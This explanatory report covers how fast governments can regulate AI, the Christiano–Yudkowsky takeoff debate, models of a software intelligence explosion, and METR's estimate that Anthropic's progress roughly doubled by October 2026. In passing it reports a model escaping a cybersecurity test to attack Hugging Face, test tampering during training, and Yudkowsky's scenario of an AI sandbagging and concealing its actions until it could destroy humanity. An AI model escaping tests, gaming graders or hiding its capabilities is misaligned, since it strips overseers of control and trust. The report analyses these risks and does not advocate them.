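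Governments may also have to regulate AI without the kind of evidence they had for earlier weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that earlier arms treaties followed the use of the weapons, so governments could learn from what had happened. It argues that rules for transformative AI would have to be in place before deployment, and conjectures that the time between credible evidence of danger and deployment will be shorter than those treaties took to develop. The paper acknowledges that this is a guess, but the first chemical weapons inspections took 13 years, so the conjecture could hold even if that time lasted several years.

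### Acting without a new law

Officials can move in days or weeks if an existing law already gives them the power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government, and gave officials 90 days to begin collecting the reports. Such demands for information speed up recognition and diagnosis but don't settle how to respond to a danger. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the order placed few binding constraints on developing models. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had completed its proposed rule for regular reporting.

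American agencies can also issue a rule first and ask for comments afterwards if they have "good cause", such as a public health emergency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counts 55 major rules that agencies issued by this and similar routes in response to COVID-19. Outside the pandemic, agencies issued between two and ten major rules a year without a prior proposal. The COVID-19 rules were less likely to include estimates of their economic effects. These faster routes do not give an agency new powers, so a regulator with no authority over AI developers would still have to wait for Congress.

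Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Council adopt emergency measures proposed by the Commission without Parliament. The Commission proposed 14 such measures between 2020 and 2023. They must be targeted, temporary and economic, so the Council might use Article 122 for a short response to an AI-driven financial crisis but could not use it to create a permanent regulator. Urgency can also reduce preparation in ordinary lawmaking. The European Ombudsman (2026) examined three cases in which the Commission had treated proposals as urgent and skipped steps that its own rules required.

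Institutions can use some of these shortcuts before they need them. The Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of January 2024, six months before the AI Act entered into force, so it could start building a staff without waiting for the Act. Legislators can also let officials update a rule without reopening the law. For example, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, but the Commission can change this threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that such thresholds may become less useful, because developers can now improve a model's abilities by using more computation when it answers questions.

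## Why do some expect years of dangerous but survivable AI systems?

Laws and treaties that take years to work are useful only if dangerous AI systems appear years before uncontrollable ones. The best-known argument that this will happen comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped OpenAI develop the technique of training chatbots on human ratings. His argument, in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018), has two premises.

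The first premise is that somebody usually builds a slightly worse version of something before the thing itself, because the worse version is easier to build. So before anyone has an AI system that outperforms people at everything, someone should have one that falls a little short.

The second premise is that an AI system slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. Christiano needs this premise because many prototypes achieve nothing. Inventors built plenty of aeroplanes that could not fly, and none of them changed how people travelled. If both premises hold, the most powerful AI systems will arrive in a world that weaker ones have already transformed. Christiano guessed that AI that could make the world economy grow by 50% a year would come years, rather than months or decades, before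 AI that could make it grow by 100%.

Christiano thought that history supported this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. There was no slightly worse atomic bomb before the Trinity test. Governments learned after that leap, whereas Christiano expected AI to develop without one, which would give them time to learn along the way. The nuclear precedent therefore does not support his argument, even though people often cite both as reasons to expect a learning period.

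### The test of world output

Christiano made his view testable by predicting that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within one year. He likewise predicted an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the later debate, puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, which means growth of 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires worldwide growth of 19% a year, which no government could overlook.

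However, output can pass this test even if most of the growth comes in one year. Suppose output grows by 3% a year for three years and then by 83% in the fourth. It has doubled in four years without doubling in any one of them, so the prediction comes true, but the public has had only one year of extraordinary growth in which to notice that something was happening.

### From small failures to lasting fixes

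If weaker AI systems visibly transform the world first, nobody has to solve every safety problem in advance. But institutions can learn from those systems only if the systems fail in smaller ways, the public sees the failures, and the fixes still work on stronger systems.

An incident from 2026 fits the idea of small early failures. An OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, was horrified, but also grateful that the failure had appeared in an easy, preventable form. He added that OpenAI's poor precautions let everyone else conclude that the people involved were just incompetent, and that the same escape from a careful company would have been more frightening and harder to dismiss.

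Weak AI systems can still cause large failures, because the damage also depends on how many copies are running and what they control. A mediocre system in charge of a power grid could do more harm than a brilliant one in a sealed laboratory.

The public may also see less than Christiano expected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known critic of his argument, points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy causes most of the delay after that. An AI system that designed one in an hour would change little that ordinary people notice. He expects world output to stay on its usual trend until the world ends abruptly.

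Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries and robotics. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would make in each calendar year once AI could do all their intellectual work. People who expect a fast takeoff think that AI would become vastly superhuman within months of automating AI research, while physical technology hardly improved, and that new machines would then arrive all at once. People who expect a slow takeoff think that AI must first automate the factories that supply it, so the physical signs would come earlier. Even they expect the world to become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about extinction expect no takeoff at all.

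Technical fixes may stop working as AI systems improve. In training, AI systems sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said he thinks that correcting such faults and building better graders to score the systems' work will help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves during the takeoff.

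A remedy that works for three generations of models lasts three years if a new generation arrives annually. If a new generation arrives every three months, the remedy lasts nine months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

Apparent success with weak systems can also mislead people. Yudkowsky imagines an early AI system that partly understands its situation and starts avoiding actions its operators would object to. The operators conclude that it has become safer, although it may only have learned what they can detect. Problems will also become harder to diagnose. Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*).

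OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that because people can learn during a takeoff, it may be safer for one to start soon. If developers wait, he argues, more computing power will accumulate, and a later breakthrough could exploit it all at once. Starting earlier would make a slow takeoff more likely. This makes sense if people learn more in a year during the takeoff than in a year before it, which is plausible, since researchers would have powerful systems to study and legislators would have real products to regulate. But critics object that a company cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. If the speed depends mostly on the technology, hurrying would shorten the time before takeoff without slowing the takeoff itself.

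### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied to Christiano's essay in 2021. He accepted that a slightly worse version of a technology nearly always exists first, but denied that the worse version has to matter. An hour before physicists started the first nuclear reactor, for example, there was a reactor that could almost sustain a chain reaction. He also asked for an example of a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value. In his view, an AI system could have nearly all the technology of a world-changing one but almost none of its effect.

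A small improvement in ability can also cause a large change in behaviour. In Yudkowsky's comparison, an AI system that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait, because it would get caught, but one that can hide everything has reason to act. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a numerical example in which an AI system's intelligence doubles every six months and it needs four times its present level to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to behave well for a year and pretend to be less capable than it is. During that year institutions would see no failures to learn from, even though its abilities were growing smoothly.

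The two men argued most about chimpanzees. The step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons. The first step produced a somewhat cleverer animal, but the second produced one that builds spaceships and nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky concludes that a modest change in a mind's design can produce a huge range of new abilities, and that AI developers might find such a change by accident. Although seven million years of intermediate species separated chimpanzees from humans, that period corresponds to only about one year if we scale 500 million years of animal evolution to the history of AI since 1955.

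Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, not for doing science, so it left easy improvements in tool-making and reasoning unused. Once selection began to favor those abilities, they improved very quickly. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make a product ten times better, the companies will probably make it long before a large stock of unused improvements builds up.

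Yudkowsky answered that evolution selected humans for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans, yet the resulting intelligence also let them work out nuclear physics and build nuclear power stations. Similarly, companies that aim for usefulness could still hit upon a design that suddenly works in many fields.

Christiano's reply seems to show that the chimpanzee example does not settle the question, but it does not show that AI progress will be smooth. Other examples do not settle it either, because each side can find technologies that developed the way it expects AI to develop. Chess programs improved gradually over decades, while AlphaGo was a sudden leap over earlier Go programs.

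Yudkowsky's deeper reason for expecting a sudden takeoff is that AI systems could improve themselves, and then growth rates set by human researchers would no longer be a guide. Christiano agrees that self-improvement would lead to runaway growth, but he expects AI systems that are mediocre at improving AI to come before any that are great at it, so the acceleration would be gradual. At the time of the debate, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

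AI progress since 2021 supports Christiano's first premise. AI systems became very good at mathematics and programming while still worse than people at many other tasks, so useful but limited systems did come first. His second premise has less support, because world output has come nowhere near doubling in four years.

### Davidson's model of a continuous but fast takeoff

Tom Davidson's 2023 model shows how a takeoff without jumps can still be short. It ranks AI systems by *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The best systems of the time had used about 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, and an earlier study had estimated that human-level AI would need around 10<sup>35</sup>. Davidson estimated that an AI system would need between ten and a billion times as much effective compute to do 100% of human work as to do 20% of it, with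 the most likely values around 10,000 times.

In the model, two kinds of feedback speed up progress across this gap. Impressive AI systems attract investors, who pay for larger training runs, and AI systems take over a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. But extra AI researchers cannot make a months-long training run finish sooner or instantly build a chip factory. To account for these limits on progress, Davidson borrowed a formula from economics that describes how far one input can replace another. He ran the model many times with different assumptions. In his central forecast, AI took about three years to go from doing 20% of work to doing 100%, and about another year to become far superhuman.

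If the gap is 10,000-fold, AI crosses it in four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, two years if it grows a hundredfold a year, and one year if it grows 10,000-fold a year. AI passes through every intermediate level in each case, but spends much less time at each one when growth is fast.

Davidson's four years (three plus one) would allow two rounds of learning if each round took two years and the first crisis came on the first day. The EU's AI Act took more than four years to go from proposal to enforcement against the companies behind general-purpose models.

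The model's dates are now outdated. Davidson expected investors to recognize AI's importance in about 2034 and human-level AI to arrive in about 2043. Within months of publication, the first date looked too late. By November 2026, forecasters were arguing about whether AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance at somewhat under 50%.

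### Christiano's forecasts in November 2026

Christiano himself now thinks there may be very little time. He told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the same year nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went at full speed without precautions. He put the three-year risk near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

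Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking as a private citizen, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). Christiano had changed his mind after AI systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month and new measurements showed AI progress speeding up. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft.

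The forecast does not fit the timescale of the 2018 argument, at least in the one-in-three case. If superintelligence arrives within a year, it will arrive in a fairly ordinary economy. World output would have to grow by more than 80% in that year to complete a four-year doubling by then, so by Christiano's definition the takeoff would almost certainly be fast. Weaker AI systems would not have transformed the world first, perhaps because companies had no time to put one generation to use before the next replaced it. In 2018 Christiano considered the objection that very powerful AI would spread much faster than weaker AI. He answered that slightly weaker AI would spread at an intermediate speed, but that answer works only if the slightly weaker AI arrives long enough before the very powerful AI.

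His description of how a takeoff would happen has changed much less. He still expects AI systems to take over AI research gradually and thinks weaker systems can give a warning. Nichols reports that Christiano called October's advances in mathematics "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people, because something similar could happen in machine learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds that, except for the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016.

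Christiano is now much less hopeful about institutions. He sees "very little chance" of a transition that looks smooth, and thinks risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for institutions to notice when things start to go wrong and respond appropriately. If he is right, the learning cycle could fail at the recognition stage even if the weaker systems provide plenty of warnings.

Other forecasters still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two forecasters how likely an intelligence explosion before 2029 was, if it meant producing AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If nothing decisive happens before then, governments have time for about six two-year learning cycles, whereas they would not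 have time for one if superintelligence arrived within a year.

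## How could better software alone compress years of AI progress into months?

Chip factories take years to build, so superintelligence within a year would have to come mainly from better software running on existing chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. A *software intelligence explosion* is a version of this in which AI systems improve AI software and progress accelerates even though the stock of chips stays fixed.

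"Software" here means everything except the hardware, including training algorithms, training data and the programs that let a language model use tools. Researchers assume a fixed stock of chips to test whether software would be enough by itself. In practice companies would keep buying chips, so this assumption biases the forecasts toward slower progress.

### How the loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The loop starts once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers. Training a leading model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company that has finished training can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025, Eth and Davidson thought the number of copies was probably in the hundreds of thousands and would reach many millions within a few years.

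The company then puts the copies to work on AI research. If they find a way to do the same work with half the computation, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, and this larger workforce starts looking for the next improvement. The company can also use the gain to train a more capable model, whose copies are better researchers.

Two things hold the loop back. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more effort. Adding researchers also helps less and less, because they may duplicate each other's efforts or struggle to divide up the most valuable work, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes.

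Eth and Davidson illustrate these forces with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its first two papers have doubled efficiency, so the company now has two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

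Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers. The two researchers finish in a month and a half, and the doubling times keep shrinking fast enough that infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Physical limits would stop the process well before then. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether each doubling of efficiency takes more or less than twice as many papers as the one before.

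### The equation

Economists have long used a similar equation for technological progress in general. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of *A* = *k* × *L*<sup>λ</sup> × *A*<sup>−β</sup>

where *k* is a constant that sets the starting speed. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 0.6, doubling their number makes progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of their work overlaps. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency slows a research team of fixed size to about 71% of its previous pace.

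With a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to software efficiency, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>, and each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which is usually written as *r* = λ/β > 1. Here *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

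The table shows ten doublings, which together make the software 1,024 times as efficient. In each case λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes one month.

| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (*r* = 1) | β = 0.75 (*r* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
| Fifth doubling | 0.8 months | 1 month | 1.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2.5 months |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 months | 10 months | 17 months |

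Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that the effective compute used for AI development has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that pace, a thousandfold gain takes about three years. AI would make the same gain in seven and a half months if *r* were 1.2, and in 17 months if it were 0.8.

So the window could be short even if progress slowed with every doubling. Suppose a decisive capability lies ten doublings beyond the full automation of AI research. Institutions that need two years for a learning cycle would get through only 0.3 of a cycle in the faster case and 0.7 in the slower one.

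Eth and Davidson give a more pessimistic example of the loop, where *r* is 0.7 and researchers never duplicate each other's work. Each doubling of software efficiency then takes 35% longer than the last, but if the first takes a month, software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. They guess that this roughly matches the yearly improvement in leading AI systems at the time, which came from more and better chips as well as better software. But the improvement in their example would start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

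The starting speed can matter more than *r*. If the first doubling took six months instead of one, all the times in the table would be six times as long. Ten doublings would then take almost four years if *r* were 1.2, which is enough time for one complete round of learning. If *r* were 0.8, they would take more than eight years, enough for four rounds.

### What past research suggests about *r*

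Researchers can't observe *r* for automated AI research before it exists, so they estimate it from human research. They compare the growth in software efficiency with the growth in the effort that produced it. For example, the typical algorithm in computer science became about 28% more efficient each year when applied to large datasets, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn that this figure deserves little trust.

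They rely more on estimates by the research group Epoch AI. In image recognition, Epoch's central estimate of *r* was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for systems that learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4, because these figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. Finally, they lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, since past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. (A later section takes up this limit.)

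The range includes both acceleration and slowdown, and there are good reasons to doubt the data. Epoch measured effort by counting researchers, but their average quality may have changed. Its image-recognition study measured how efficiently people could train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, found that their estimates for image recognition, trial-and-error learning and language models also included values above and below 1, and that the measures of both effort and results were very imperfect.

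A fixed stock of chips may also cut off some of the sources of past progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of that progress might be due to better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that help more as training runs get larger. If so, AIs doing research without being able to enlarge their training runs would gain less from such innovations than human researchers did. However, it also describes some earlier estimates as too conservative.

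The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats many mediocre researchers as a substitute for one brilliant one, which implies that enough first-year students could do better AI research than the person who led the development of the first GPT models. His own model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per chip on those tasks.

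An explosion requires AI to quickly become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If it only became cheaper, the work that still needed people would hold up progress. If it only took on more tasks, companies would have to spread the same chips over more and more work.

Tadepalli finds that capability is probably growing fast enough, but he is less certain about efficiency. The amount of work AI does with a given amount of computation has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research workforce has grown about 2.4-fold. After converting both to continuous growth rates, he gets an *r* for efficiency of 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

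Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in his result. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. With better measurements of this rate, governments could therefore learn a good deal about whether to expect an explosion.

Governments would learn less from them about how much time they have. At Tadepalli's central estimate, a drop of about 6% in the returns on efficiency research would bring them to 1, which rules out an explosion in his model. But in the example above, lowering *r* from 1.07 to 1 would only lengthen the first ten doublings from about nine months to ten.

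### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Eth and Davidson asked whether progress would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden then asked how fast it would become and how far it would go before slowing. They imagine a company that replaces every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies its research labour by 900. They add computing power for experiments as a second input and hold it constant. They also assume that *r* falls a little with each doubling until it reaches zero, when nobody can improve the software any further.

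The model needs four numbers:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (*r*) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Benefit of extra researchers working in parallel (λ, reduced to allow for fixed computing power) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

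The initial speed-up is much smaller than 900-fold because researchers get in each other's way and have to share computing power. Five AI researchers surveyed about such a workforce gave answers implying that software progress would be about ten times as fast. Their answers about separate sources of improvement, such as fewer bugs and better use of small experiments, implied a 28-fold speed-up. The equation gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of eight, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made many of the easy improvements. They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, by a measure that counts gains in ability as well as efficiency, so an eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about 11 days.

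They started *r* at 1.4, Epoch's estimate for image recognition. They doubled it to 2.8 to account for better models as well as cheaper ones, and raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. Then they lowered it to 3 because experiments would have no extra computing power, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware, and to 1.2 because improvements would be harder to find by the time AI research was automated. The result is sensitive to every one of these adjustments. Without the doubling for better models, for example, the same calculation would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow from the start.

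The limits of software are harder still to estimate. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10<sup>28</sup> calculations. By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning, so AI training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched a person. They suggest that it could then surpass a person, because a brain receives little data for its size, spends much of its time on things unrelated to AI research, and has to communicate with other brains through language. Allowing a wide margin on both steps, they conclude that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient.

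They ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges and counted how often it compressed a given amount of progress into a short period. A "year of progress" means a year of overall AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, from chips and software together. They assume that software contributed half of it, so software alone has to make six years' worth of its usual progress to equal three years of overall progress.

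| Version of the model | At least 3 years of progress within 1 year | Within 4 months | At least 10 years of progress within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 57% | 41% | 18% | 12% |
| Allowing for the time to retrain models | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| AI takes over research gradually, over five years | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

Davidson and Houlden round the results of the main version to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. They think progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as in recent years, and might be more than ten times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast unless someone finds a radically different way of building AI.

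Three years separated GPT-2, which produced mostly incoherent text, from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that version from o3, which reasons through problems step by step. The software intelligence explosion would begin with systems that already matched experts at AI research, so a similar advance would probably make them far better than people in many fields. Davidson and Houlden think it more likely than not that AI would advance almost as far in one year as it normally would in 38 months, the time the EU needed to agree its AI Act.

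### Are the inputs just guesses?

Critics have objected that the forecast looks much more rigorous than its inputs justify. Much of the estimated initial speed-up rests on a few researchers' guesses. The range for the limits of software assumes, among other things, that a learning algorithm better than the brain's would improve efficiency 3 to 30 times. Known physical laws do little to settle whether that figure should instead be 300 times, or three million. On this view, the equations and simulations make hunches look like evidence, and readers who see only the percentages will trust them too much.

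Davidson agreed that the limits are especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair, which would make the most extreme explosions more likely. But he defended the model, which is only four lines of code, because it shows what a person's assumptions imply and lets others substitute their own. He also argued that there is some evidence, though it is weak. The estimates of *r* leave a real chance that progress will slow early, and ten years of progress from software alone would require larger efficiency gains than AI researchers have ever measured. The original paper had already warned "Garbage in, garbage out" and told readers not to trust the exact numbers.

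Some results depend on the guesses more than others. When Davidson raised the upper limit on how far AI could surpass human learning, from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> times, the chance of three years of progress within one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose from about 15% to roughly 25%. Three years of progress usually falls well short of the limits, so their exact position matters less.

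The three-year result is also the more important one for institutions, because it would already leave too little time for a two-year learning cycle. It depends on estimates of the initial speed-up and *r*, both of which could be wrong. But even if the true chance were half of Davidson and Houlden's estimate, it would be about 30%, which is high enough for governments to plan for.

### How long does each trip around the loop take?

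Real improvements come in steps, although the equation treats progress as smooth. A company has to design a new model, train it and put it to work before that model can help build the next one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the length of this cycle the "generation time". It ranges from seconds for an AI system that rewrites its own instructions and tools, to months for training a new model, to decades for inventing a new way to print chips.

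Ord shows that, however large each improvement is, progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. That seems very unlikely, so he thinks it plausible that progress would accelerate for a while, settle at a steady rate much faster than today's, and finally level off. This is slower than the simple equation suggests, but it could still leave institutions little time to learn, since one doubling a month would produce about a thousandfold gain in ten months.

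Long training runs might even make it harder for institutions to learn. If training a model takes three months, only two runs fit into the seven and a half months of the faster example, and each new model would have to achieve about five doublings at once, a 32-fold gain. Ord warns that larger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones. Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff relies on that chance. Companies could still make smaller improvements between training runs, since adjusting an existing model takes much less time, but outsiders might never see those versions.

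Longer training runs would not necessarily slow the loop much, because companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten them. Davidson and Houlden tested this by assuming that training has to become twice as fast whenever the pace of progress doubles. Under that assumption, software typically has to double six times instead of five before the pace doubles. The assumption made almost no difference to the forecast, as the table of results shows.

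### The slower loops through chips

Even if software alone could not sustain an explosion, AI could still speed up its own development by improving chips or making more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares these two feedback loops with the software loop, though its figures are very rough and leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

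| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that this loop alone would accelerate | Possible growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training new models (about 3 months) | 50% | A trillion times |
| Chip technology | Research on chips and on the machines that make them | Adapting factories (months) and printing enough new chips (many months) | 65% | A million times |
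| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 100,000 times, using energy captured on Earth |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns have been better. Historically, each doubling of the effort put into hardware research has led to about five doublings of the computing power a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots and factories, as long as raw materials held out.

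The authors expect AI to take over software research first, because it is entirely digital and AI companies can observe their own employees' work. Chip research would come next, because much of its knowledge passes from one specialist to another and its experiments need laboratories. Physical production would come last because it needs advanced robots. Each feedback loop would probably keep running when the next one started. The authors therefore distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion, one driven by software alone, one that also needs better chips, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI and robots to build the factories too. They put the chance of acceleration at about 75% with software and chip technology together, and about 90% with all three loops.

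A slower explosion would also involve more governments. The owners of existing chips and algorithms could carry out a software explosion alone, most likely in the United States and perhaps within a single company. An explosion that needed better chips would also depend on firms in countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. One that also needed new factories would involve mines, power stations and construction sites in many countries, which inspectors could see and governments could refuse to license.

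Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only after AI transforms physical production, because software and chip research are not enough. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and becomes extremely fast only later. Institutions would probably have several years to learn, and many of the warning signs would be visible to the public.

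In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI systems then find ways to shorten the delays in making chips, so the slower feedback loops start to drive progress before it noticeably pauses.

In the remaining, bumpier scenario, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, while the chip loops take much longer to get going. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, as in the earlier example. If that gain fell short of a decisive capability, governments would suddenly face much more powerful AI systems but could then have years to learn how to control them. If it were enough to reach a decisive capability, the slowdown would come too late to help.

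## How much was AI speeding up AI research by late 2026?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast starts from AI systems that can do all the work of AI researchers. No company was known to have such systems in November 2026, but AI was already doing enough of the work that outsiders were trying to measure its effect on the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training computation, headcount and AI use. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

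### Two years of progress in one

METR measured the progress of Anthropic's models with the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

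The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the team still judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

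A single jump could also produce a faster average. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was one large step in an otherwise unchanged trend. That is hard to believe because the scores of unreleased models kept climbing quickly afterwards. But a jump combined with faster growth is still possible. In dprkay's Shortform (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well.

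Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. METR therefore had to ask what caused the rise as well as how large it was.

### AI's share of the credit

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Brinsa reports that one researcher described colleagues trying far more ideas because AI could speed up implementation work that used to take a day or two. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

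AI was still mainly helping people do research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". If METR is right, the pace of progress roughly doubled well before full automation.

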